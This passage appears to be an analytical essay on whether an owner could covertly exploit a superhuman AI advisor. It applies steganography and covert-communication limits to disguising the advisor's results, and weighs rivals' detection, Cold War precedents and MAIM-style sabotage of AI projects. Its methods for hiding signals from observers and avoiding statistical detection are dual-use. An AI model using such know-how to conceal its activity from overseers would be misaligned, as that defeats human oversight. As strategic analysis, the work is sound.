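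Suppose Alice sends a daily weather report that would normally read "sunny" half the time, "cloudy" a quarter of the time and "wet" a quarter of the time, independently each day. She encrypts her message so that it looks like random 0s and 1s. She then reports "sunny" if the next digit is 0, "cloudy" if the next two are 10 and "wet" if they are 11. Bob reverses the rule to recover the digits. The reports carry an average of 1.5 secret bits a day and appear with exactly their normal frequencies.

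Her rule is a coupling, which links two random quantities without changing the probabilities of either. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) gives a theorem that every perfectly secure method works through a coupling.

Alice's disguise depends on her knowing how often each report normally occurs. If innocent reports would have said "sunny" 60% of the time, with the rest split evenly, Willie would typically have 100-to-1 evidence against her after about 226 days.

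A sender who hides messages in text from a language model has a great advantage, because the model supplies the exact probability of each possible next word. Even so, *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes one perfectly secure method that sometimes garbles the message and needs a lot of computation. An owner has no such probabilities for its own results. For example, nobody knows the exact chance that its diplomats would have won a particular concession without help.

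A sender can sometimes hide a message in innocent objects without knowing how probable each object is. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that some assumptions about the objects are unavoidable, but that they can be weak. If each object depends only on a limited number of earlier ones, the sender needs to know only that number. In the simplest case, where objects are independent and follow the same probabilities, "A then B" is exactly as likely as "B then A", whatever the probabilities of A and B, so the order can carry a secret.

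An owner could use the same symmetry by having its staff make decisions without the advisor's help and pairing each important decision with a minor one. Whenever the advisor saw that the staff were about to get the important decision wrong and the minor one right, the owner would reverse both, which would leave the total number of successes unchanged. If the staff were right half the time, the owner would now be right on three quarters of the important decisions and a quarter of the minor ones. The method would also work at other hit rates.

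The advisor's foresight makes it possible to choose advice that leaves no trace. *Covert Communication with Channel-State Information at the Transmitter* similarly finds that a sender, Alice, can sometimes communicate covertly at a constant rate if she knows in advance part of the randomness that the observer, Willie, will see. But the symmetry is exact only if the rival regards the two decisions as interchangeable. A rival who knew which one mattered would see the owner getting better at the decisions that matter.

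### More evidence than the plan allowed for

The advisor can limit divergence only in the results it expects rivals to see. Suppose an owner takes a 1-point edge on 100 calls in each of nine unrelated fields. A rival watching one field has an advantage of about 8 points in detecting the advisor, but a rival who combines all nine has about 24. To be as safe against the second rival as against the first, the owner would have to cut its edge in every field to a third of a point. A similar problem arises in covert radio. *Wireless Covert Communications Aided by Distributed Cooperative Jamming over Slow Fading Channels* (2021) cites a finding that giving the warden, who tries to detect the transmission, even slightly more antennas can sharply reduce how much the sender can transmit covertly.

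Better information doesn't necessarily let a warden prevent all covert communication. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026), the warden has everything he could physically obtain about timing, noise and calibration. Alice loses the exceptions to the square-root law, but she can still transmit under the basic law, with power that falls in proportion to 1/√n.

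A new test is less dangerous to the advisor than new data, as long as the advisor has controlled the whole distribution of results. If it has matched only certain averages, a test that measures something else can expose it. This happened to the simulated chess players whose good moves came in a suspicious order.

New data can arrive long after the decisions, as archives open, former employees write memoirs, and rivals learn what each decision was worth. In the earlier example, where the owner got every $50 million call right, a rival who later identified seven of those calls would have evidence favoring an advisor over chance by 128 to 1. To leave no trace, the advisor would have to predict what historians will be able to see in 30 years, because the owner can't go back and add mistakes.

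One person can also spoil the plan by overusing the advisor. Suppose the plan allows ten extra successes in 10,000 calls, but an impatient trader who makes 500 of those calls uses the advisor on enough of them to be right 60% of the time. The 50 extra successes would be only one standard deviation in the firm's total. In the trader's own record, they would typically provide evidence of more than 20,000 to 1 for a 60% success rate over a 50% one. A rival who had looked through 20 traders to find this one should divide that by 20, which still leaves over 1,000 to 1.

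The owner may also misjudge the rival. *Robust Power Allocation in Covert Communication* (2019) warns that a transmitter that makes the wrong assumption about the channel loses covertness. In Bash, Goeckel and Towsley's theorem, Alice can use the full square-root allowance only if she knows a lower bound on Willie's noise. Otherwise the amount she sends has to grow more slowly than √n. An owner who doesn't know how much the rival can see would similarly have to hold back more than the table suggests.

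### A rival with an advisor of its own

Alice and Bob share a secret codebook that lists the signals for each message. Willie may know how they made it, but he mustn't have a copy, or he could decode Alice's transmissions as Bob does. The owner of an advisor similarly depends on keeping the advice secret. Rivals can see what the owner did but not what the advisor told it to do.

A rival with a comparable advisor could use it the way chess officials use an engine to detect cheating, by asking for advice on the owner's past decisions and counting how often the owner made the recommended choice. Suppose each decision had four reasonable options and unaided staff would choose the recommended one a quarter of the time. If the owner followed its advisor on one decision in five and left the rest to its staff, its choices would match the recommendations 40% of the time. The rival would typically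 need about 85 decisions to get evidence favoring advisor use by 100 to 1, even without knowing how any of them turned out.

The test becomes much weaker if the two advisors often disagree. If the rival's advisor agreed with the owner's only 40% of the time, the owner's match rate would be 28% and the rival would need about 2,000 decisions. The rival would also have to reconstruct what the owner knew when making each decision. And the owner's advisor, expecting the comparison, might recommend its second choice whenever that was nearly as good as its first.

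The rival's advisor could also help in other ways, for example by estimating how well the owner's staff would have done unaided, which would make the owner's unusual success easier to detect. How a contest between two such systems would end is conjecture. The owner would at least have less to hide, because it would no longer be the only one with superhuman advice.

### How far the proofs reach

The theorems on radio and steganography and Pinsker's limit are all proved. The arithmetic for yes-or-no calls follows from them if the calls are independent and the baseline is known. An advisor could not exceed these limits, however intelligent it was, as long as rivals see the same data and the assumptions hold.

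It is conjecture that wars, negotiations and discoveries are enough like independent calls for the numbers to carry over. Many of the most important events happen only once, which favours the owner because a rival has no reliable baseline for them and can't accumulate evidence. But a single result can be so improbable that it gives the owner away. *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* (2015) includes the radio version of this case, in which Alice can't safely send anything because every signal she could send might produce a reading that noise never produces.

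A superhuman advisor would be most useful for finding exceptions to the square-root law, such as decisions whose value rivals can't see, gains nobody watches and periods when the baseline is unclear. These exceptions allow much more than the law does, and a good advisor would probably find many of them. But each one depends on something rivals don't know, which the advisor can only estimate.

The owner would have trouble checking the estimate because it can't rerun its own history to see how often rivals would have noticed. By contrast, an engineer can test a hidden radio link on a friendly receiver before using it. The owner could ask outside experts to search its record for signs of help, but it would have to explain why it wanted to know.

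## What rivals did after 1945 and after Sputnik

An owner who misjudges what rivals can see will have to deal with their response. Two of the best-documented reactions to another country's technological lead are the Soviet response to the American atomic bomb and the American response to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

### What Soviet spies reported before Hiroshima

In October 1941 John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow, passed on a secret report in which British physicists concluded that an atomic bomb was possible within two or three years. The Soviet government did not act on it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway explains that the German army was advancing on Moscow, and that Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, thought his British agents' information was too good and might be a trap.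 According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises Holloway's book, Beria feared the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work with no future.

Stalin authorised a small project almost a year later. In September 1942 the State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* gave the Academy of Sciences until the following April to report on whether a uranium bomb could be built. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge, read the British report and found it convincing. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project at Los Alamos, later sent the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb's design.

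By early 1945 Moscow knew that a bomb was feasible and a good deal about how to make one. Spies had confirmed the secret bomb work that Flerov inferred when Western journals stopped publishing research on fission. Yet Holloway estimates that the Soviet project employed 1,000 people or fewer, and in May Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more at Kurchatov's laboratory. According to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, prisoners were already mining uranium in Central Asia, but they numbered only 2,295 by August.

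### Fourteen days after Hiroshima

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that put Beria in charge of a Special Committee to build a bomb. The committee had its own account at the State Bank, and no other organisation could interfere in the work or ask about it without special permission. The decree told Beria to organise more spying on foreign atomic projects.

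The Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war when Stalin told Kurchatov, the scientific head of its atomic bomb project, to ask for whatever he liked. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way in 1951. About 200,000 of them were in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany, and over 200,000 more were building facilities.

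Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked and showed how much political weight it would carry. Stalin expected the Americans to use it to shape the peace. The end of the war also freed some resources, but this can't be the whole explanation, since Germany had already surrendered when Kurchatov and Beria made their modest request in May. A rival with a spy inside the owner's project might similarly do little until the advisor had visibly changed the balance of power.

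Soviet leaders decided to copy the American plutonium bomb as closely as possible. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov's *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* reproduces a 1946 order that called the bomb a "jet engine" and required the first one to be ready for testing by 1 January 1948. Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his scientists about the stolen documents, so he used a form of parallel construction. He suggested promising ideas at meetings and let others develop them, which earned him a reputation for remarkable intuition.

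The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 20 months behind schedule. Carnegie Quarterly reports estimates that it would have done so by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. Stealing the method saved two or three years by those estimates, or one or two according to Burr (2009). Keeping the design secret would have prolonged the American monopoly, but probably not beyond the early 1950s.

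### Debris over the Pacific

The Soviet Union kept its test secret because it didn't want to give the United States a reason to build weapons faster, but the secret lasted only 25 days.

On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filter papers to trap airborne particles. One paper, exposed for three hours, gave 85 radioactive counts per minute. Northrup and Rock, in *The Detection of Joe 1* (1966), recall that the Air Force had lowered its alert threshold from 100 counts to 50 only a month earlier. But a second paper from the same plane gave 153, which would have exceeded either threshold.

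This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had all had natural causes. On that record alone, the chance that the next one was real looked like about one in a hundred. The samples supplied much stronger evidence. Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces a mixture of radioactive elements that decay at different known rates, so the proportions reveal the mixture's age. Suppose one element has a half-life of 13 days and another hardly decays at all. After t days, the ratio of the first to the second is

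R = R₀ × 2^(−t/13)

where R₀ is the ratio in fresh debris. If R has fallen to three quarters of R₀, the debris is about five days old. Other pairs of elements provide independent checks.

By 16 September special flights had collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Scientists concluded that someone had exploded a plutonium bomb in late August, and weather experts traced the air back to Soviet territory. Plutonium recovered from rainwater in Alaska later ruled out a reactor accident. The detection programme nearly lost its funding during this work because a Defense Department research board had ordered it to stop spending. The board's chairman had to reverse the order.

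President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Burr thinks Soviet leaders were probably stunned, because they hadn't known that the United States could detect it. They had considered what they would reveal, but not evidence they didn't know anyone was collecting.

### Why American analysts expected 1953

American intelligence had known for years that the Soviet Union wanted an atomic bomb, but misjudged its progress. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the estimates got worse. In October 1946, CIA analysts predicted a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated that estimate five days before the first Soviet test, and again three days before Truman announced the test.

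The analysts believed that the Soviet Union had too little uranium ore, because pre-war geological surveys had found little. But they had evidence that the surveys were wrong. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal, and there was no plausible non-nuclear use for such a large amount. Each month's shipment could have supported the production of 60 tons of uranium.

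The analysts noticed that the calcium implied a large programme, but decided that the Soviet Union had too little ore for one. They should have treated the calcium as evidence about the ore supply. Suppose they had initially been 95% sure that the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and the calcium shipments were 100 times more likely if it wasn't. The odds would then have become about 5 to 1 against a shortage.

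The CIA's director told Congress that the estimated date of the first Soviet nuclear test had been wrong by only a few months, but that was true only of the earliest date considered possible. Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, says the test came one to four years earlier than expected. A rival assessing a hidden advisor could similarly underestimate it by dismissing signs of rapid progress because they conflict with common beliefs about chips or algorithms.

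### What the monopoly achieved

For four years only the United States had the bomb. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control dangerous atomic work everywhere. The United States would give up its weapons in stages as the controls took effect, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first, and insisted on keeping its veto.

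The order of these steps mattered because neither side trusted the other. The American plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before it could be sure that nobody else was building a bomb. According to F. G. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in six months. The UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily wanting an agreement.

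Some Americans considered attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced military planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed their country should never strike first. Military doubts also counted against preventive war. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves defeat the country.

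The monopoly also produced few clear diplomatic gains. Truman later said that an ultimatum had made Stalin withdraw his troops from Iran in 1946, but historians have found no record of one. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States moved bombers to Britain, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. Western aircraft kept the city supplied, and Stalin lifted the blockade the next May. Fear of the bomb may have been one reason he didn't attack the aircraft.

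Historians explain these meagre results in different ways. Holloway emphasises that Stalin expected the United States to threaten him and believed that giving way would invite more threats, so he became less willing to compromise. A second explanation is that the United States had very few bombs. Carnegie Quarterly gives totals of nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, and says that Fuchs's information let Moscow know how small the arsenal was. American restraint may also have mattered, since Washington never worked out a clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions.

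These explanations are compatible, and they are hard to separate using the historical record because the United States made so few explicit threats. Nobody knows what Stalin would have done if Truman had had 500 bombs and a reputation for using them. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians are wary of general lessons, however much policymakers want them.

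The comparison with an advisor is also imperfect, because after Japan surrendered the bomb was valuable to the United States mainly as a threat. An advisor could go on producing money, inventions and better decisions without its owner threatening anyone, so its owner might gain more from a four-year lead than Truman did. But the American case gives an owner little reason to hope that a well-known lead will persuade rivals to submit.

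Truman approved work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, four months after announcing the Soviet test. That April a report by his advisers, NSC 68, recommended massive military spending. He hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded the South in June. American defence spending then rose from about $14 billion in the 1950 fiscal year to $53 billion in 1953, mostly because of the war. Burr says that having the bomb made Stalin bolder about supporting the invasion.

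### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. It weighed 84 kilograms and sent out a radio signal that amateurs around the world could hear. A second satellite, six times as heavy and carrying a dog, followed a month later. The first American attempt to launch a satellite failed in December, when the rocket exploded on the launch pad.

The Sputnik launch showed that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead to America. It revealed little else about Soviet engineering, and the idea of a satellite was not new, since both countries had announced in 1955 that they planned to launch one. American officials already had reason to believe the Soviets had such a rocket, because Moscow had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957, but Sputnik was much harder for the public to ignore than that announcement.

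President Eisenhower tried to calm people down, but he and Congress soon acted:

- In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to manage advanced military research, including work on space.
- In July Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, a civilian space agency, which opened on 1 October.
- In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised about $1 billion over four years for student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

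US spending after Sputnik grew fastest where budgets had been small. The National Science Foundation received $40 million for the 1958 fiscal year and $134 million for 1959. NASA and its predecessor spent $89 million in 1958, $401 million in 1960 and $5.9 billion in 1966. Most of that increase came after President Kennedy decided in 1961 to send astronauts to the Moon, so Sputnik was only the first of its causes. Total defence spending rose only slightly under Eisenhower, from about $45 billion in 1957 to $48 billion in 1960.

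Much of the response consisted of things people already wanted. Supporters of federal aid to education had been losing votes in Congress for years, and Sputnik let them present their cause as national defence. The United States also had its own rockets and engineers, so it didn't need to copy the Soviet ones. The Army launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. A rival that learns of an advisor may be able to respond just as quickly if it has a similar project that is short of money or political support.

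### The missile gap

Soviet missile tests and satellites also made Americans believe in a Soviet lead that didn't exist. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* links the 1957 missile test to the boasts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made afterward. He later claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In early 1960 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. Air Force estimates were higher, and Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in that year's presidential election.

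The Soviet Union had shown that it could build such a missile, but American analysts had to guess how many it was building, and Soviet secrecy made a large hidden force seem plausible. U-2 spy planes found little sign of one, but they had photographed only part of the country. If the photographs covered 30% of the possible base sites and the bases were scattered at random, the planes would have missed all of them about half the time if there were two, but only about once in 1,250 times if there were 20. Finding nothing was therefore evidence of a small force, though much weaker evidence if the Soviet Union had put its bases where the planes were unlikely to photograph them, or had not yet started building them.

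The United States recovered its first photographs from a spy satellite in August 1960. Satellite photographs led intelligence analysts to cut their estimate of the Soviet missile force to between 10 and 25 launchers by September 1961. The true number was probably about 10 or fewer. Sputnik may have helped make this correction possible, because it had passed over other countries without their permission, which left the Soviet Union in a weak position to object when American satellites did the same.

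By then the United States had already begun to arm itself against Soviet missiles that did not exist. Eisenhower had sped up American missile programmes and agreed to place shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. In early 1961 Kennedy asked for faster production of submarine missiles and more capacity to build Minutemen, although his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters that there was no missile gap. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines.

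The false estimate doesn't explain the whole build-up, because the Air Force and Navy wanted missiles anyway and it continued after the estimate fell. But McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

Khrushchev had therefore provoked much of the response that a real missile lead would have brought, without having the missiles. The owner of a moderately useful advisor could make the same mistake. If rivals saw one spectacular success but not the advisor's limits, they might prepare for something far more powerful, and the owner could correct them only by revealing those limits.

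### How the responses compare

| Who responded | What they had learned | How quickly they acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1941–45 | That a bomb was feasible, and later much of the method, from spies | Almost a year to start a small project | Research |
| Soviet Union, from August 1945 | That the United States had a working bomb and would use it | Two weeks to start a crash programme, four years to test a bomb | Copied the bomb, negotiated without agreement and resisted pressure |
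| United States, from September 1949 | That the Soviet Union had a bomb, and that it used plutonium | Four months to approve work on a hydrogen bomb | Built more powerful weapons |
| United States, from October 1957 | That the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but little about its design | Four months to launch a satellite, a year to open NASA | Expanded its own programmes |
| United States, 1957–61 | A missile force that did not exist | Began within months and continued for years | Built and deployed missiles |

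The Soviet Union moved slowly when it had detailed secret reports of the method, but reacted to a public demonstration within two weeks. The United States also did far more after Sputnik than after the missile test six weeks earlier. Stolen designs did speed up the Soviet programme once it had begun. An owner who is found out therefore has two separate problems. Proof that the advisor works can make rivals start a race, and a leak of how it works helps them finish sooner.

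Neither rival went to war to stop the other's programme, though some Americans had considered it. That may be poor evidence of how states would treat a more dangerous lead, because Stalin was too weak to attack the United States in 1945, and by 1957 both countries had hydrogen bombs.

The table also includes only leads that somebody revealed or boasted about. Suppose there were 20 secret leads, and rivals discovered ten and started crash programmes in response to eight. A historian who knew only about the ten would conclude that 80% of leads provoke a race, when the true figure was 40%. A few leads, such as Ultra and GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography, came to light only after they had stopped mattering, and neither of these set off a race while it was secret. Nobody knows how many others there were. The record may also be skewed because people write fewer books about rivals who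 learned of a lead and did nothing.

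## How states and companies might respond to a suspected superhuman AI

Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States attacked the other to stop its programme. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect states to be less patient with a rival that is about to pull far ahead in AI. They describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states will sabotage any rival's AI project that is a bid to dominate the others. Because every state knows this, none should dare to try.

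In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. If the state lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expected it to succeed or fail.

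Rival states would begin with espionage, which they carry out anyway. Hackers might then secretly sabotage a training run. If that failed, the rivals could launch open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says the proposal treats physical attacks as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss in advance which activities would provoke which response. Their main red line is "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. They also advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

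Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. They must therefore notice the project in time and be able to damage it. A finished advisor is hard to sabotage because a copy might run on a single server, and bombing the data centre that trained it could come too late. MAIM is better suited to deterring someone from building an advisor than to disarming someone who already has one.

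### How sure a rival has to be

Let p be the probability a rival gives to the hidden advisor, L the loss it expects from waiting if the advisor exists, and C the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile on average if

p × L > C

so the rival should act once p rises above C/L. The table assumes a prior of 1 in 10,000 and, as in the earlier example, an advisor that is right 60% of the time on calls an unaided owner would get right half the time.

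| Loss from waiting, as a multiple of the cost of acting | Probability at which to act | Evidence needed | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1,100 to 1 | 348 |
| 100 | 1% | 100 to 1 | 229 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 to 1 | 114 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | None | 0 |

The sceptic who wanted posterior odds of 100 to 1 had to watch about 690 calls. A rival in the third row needs to watch only 114, and will act while still 99.9% sure that there is no advisor. By Ville's inequality, up to one honest owner in ten could eventually produce evidence that strong by luck. A rival in the last row should attack before seeing any results.

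That result is absurd because the inputs are unrealistic. War with a nuclear-armed state could harm the attacker nearly as much as domination would, so L can't be 10,000 times C. The ratio is large only for responses that do the attacker little harm. Suppose the rival would lose 1,000 units if it were dominated. A secret cyberattack would lose it 10 units and works half the time, so the attack is worthwhile if p is above 10/(0.5 × 1,000), or 2%. Missile strikes would lose it 400 units, because the other side will retaliate, and work 80% of the time, so they are worthwhile only if p is above 50%. Evidence too weak to justify war can therefore still justify sabotage.

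*Against racing to AGI* warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage infeasible. Deterrence would then depend on threatening missile attacks, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. In the example, the rival would have no attack worth making until it was 50% sure, and after that its only option would be war.

### Why hiding the advisor can provoke an attack

How much a rival loses by waiting depends on whether it will get another chance to act. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that a state is less likely to strike pre-emptively if it believes it has time to respond. If AI's benefits grow gradually, the weaker side loses by attacking and can bear the results of waiting. If the benefits arrive abruptly and give a decisive advantage, the weaker side has a stronger incentive to attack.

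Concealment can make a gradual lead look abrupt. Suppose the rival reviews its policy once a year and has the same cyberattack available. If the owner works in the open, the rival thinks a real advisor would have a 10% chance of putting the owner out of reach before the next review. The attack would save 500 units on average, so waiting loses 10% of that, or 50, and the rival should attack only if it is more than 20% sure the advisor is real. If the owner works in secret, the chance of the owner getting out of reach before the review might be 60%. Waiting then loses 300 units, and the threshold falls to about 3.3%.

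An owner could therefore hide well and still end up worse off. If the disguise cut the rival's suspicion from 15% to 5%, the owner would face an attack that it would have avoided in the open. Hiding helps only if it reduces suspicion by more than it reduces the rival's threshold for attacking.

A rival may also notice the concealment itself. In a commentary in AI Frontiers, Arnold expects a state to spread false information that understates its progress, since this might prevent sabotage. He thinks the standoff would become more dangerous if a rival detected such a campaign.

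A company that hides a superhuman advisor could endanger its country. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that foreign governments may overestimate the links between American AI companies and the US government. They quote research that found Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. If a company hid an advisor from its own government, that government might face sabotage without knowing why.

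### Pressure to strike first

In AI Frontiers, Arnold criticised the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) because states can't reliably judge each other's progress. He worries that a state could act on a false alarm, or miss a real breakthrough until it is too late to respond. A rival with ambiguous evidence can wait for more or attack immediately. Sudden progress would leave little time to wait, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies would have to monitor many laboratories at once.

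Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other will attack if it believes a breakthrough is close, so each has a reason to attack first. The owner of a hidden advisor could be drawn in even if it only wanted to make money, because a rival's suspicion alone would endanger it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the same fear need not lead to nuclear war. Let V be the value of victory, π the probability that a first strike disarms the other side, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of striking. If waiting is safe, a strike is worthwhile only when V exceeds

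V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 1 and D = 100, the threshold is about 12 if the strike is 90% likely to succeed, 102 if it is 50% likely and 910 if it is 10% likely. Weapons that can survive a first strike keep the chance of success, π, low, so almost no prize is worth the risk. The paper argues that a race to human-level AI offers no such protection and makes waiting unsafe, because the winner would dominate the loser completely and the loser could not retaliate.

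That conclusion depends on AI making retaliation impossible. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that AI can do this, because the leader would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level. Reaching that point with an advisor that only answers questions would take longer than in the model, since people would still have to build and deploy whatever it designed.

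Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could cause mistaken attacks, but they blame the race for superintelligence, which would exist with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They are right that the danger doesn't begin with MAIM, but a government that prepares and threatens sabotage gives its rivals more reason to fear an attack.

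### Would the threat stop anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, wrote the best-known critique of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr summarises their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing what the three called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

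The RAND researchers also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that continues its project and is attacked loses no more than it would by giving the project up. Suppose a finished project is worth 100 and has a 10% chance of escaping sabotage. Continuing is worth 10 on average, before the cost of the work, while stopping is worth nothing. An attack would have to destroy something besides the project to change that calculation.

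Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the project continues. The state would have to spend money on defence that it could have spent on research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored warnings and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn that its intentions were hostile. This is a reasonable case for slowing a visible project, but less convincing for a secret one, because rivals can't warn a state about work they haven't noticed.

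Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with critics about red lines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* lists a clearly communicated red line among the elements of deterrence, but Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague one can work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no one has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague red lines deter, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A vague red line also leaves the owner of a superhuman advisor unable to tell which success would provoke a response.

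The threat of sabotage may even encourage concealment. MAIM depends on rivals being able to see a project, but an owner who expects them to sabotage any project they see has a strong reason to hide it.

### Promises and protection

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while keeping up in AI and making their societies harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so there would be no single moment when one side had to strike or surrender. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

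Mazarr's plan includes dispersing, concealing and defending AI infrastructure so that no one can destroy it in a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think heavy protection could provoke rivals. Both could be right, because an owner whose project can survive an attack has less reason to strike first, but a hidden project is harder for rivals to assess. The effect probably depends on whether the owner is protecting a project that rivals already know about or trying to keep them from learning of it.

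Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival may doubt that AI can give one country such power, that the United States will get it first, and that the United States would abuse it. Suppose the rival puts the probabilities of these at 40%, 30% and 50%, each assuming the previous ones happen. It would then estimate the overall danger at 6%. If reassurance reduced the last figure to 20%, its estimate would fall to 2.4%, which might prevent an attack if the rival's threshold for attacking is 3%.

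Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would take comfort from American promises. Patell and Guest admit that it is hard to make such promises credible. A government might keep its promises only until it was strong enough to break them, and its leaders or their aims might change. But these doubts matter less if rivals are already unsure that domination is possible. The owner of a secret advisor can't reassure rivals this way, because promising to use the advisor responsibly would mean admitting that it exists.

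### Responses short of an attack

A rival can try to build its own advisor, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb, or steal one. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax. A rival that steals a copy gets the same advice as the owner, so it has much less reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models. Better security could therefore prevent theft but make an attack more likely.

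Export controls could cut off the owner's supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could block access to the best AI hardware for months or years. This would hurt an owner who was still training the advisor or wanted to run thousands of copies, but would have little effect on one who already had a finished model and a few servers.

A suspicious rival could also refuse to trade or bargain. Pruet and colleagues describe "trap" structures, in which a move looks attractive until its later consequences are considered. Suppose a trade agreement benefits both sides for five steps but makes one dependent on the other at the sixth. A negotiator who can look only five steps ahead will sign it. If a rival suspects that the owner's advisor can see further, its safest option may be to accept only simple deals whose effects it can check. The rival would lose some good agreements, and so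 would an owner who was wrongly suspected. Bookmakers made a similar choice when they restricted customers without being able to prove that those customers were a threat.

Companies can't lawfully sabotage a competitor, but they can refuse to do business with it, hire its staff or complain about it to a regulator, as one hedge fund reportedly did with Jane Street.

Governments might demand an inspection. The measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* include checking the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja describe later work on putting such measures into practice as early but promising. A rival could also learn from a refusal. Suppose 90% of owners with an advisor would refuse, compared with 30% of owners without one, who might want to protect trade secrets. A refusal would triple the odds that the owner has an advisor, raising a suspicion of 2%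 to nearly 6%. In the earlier example, this is above the 3.3% threshold for an attack, so a demand meant to avoid an attack could trigger one.

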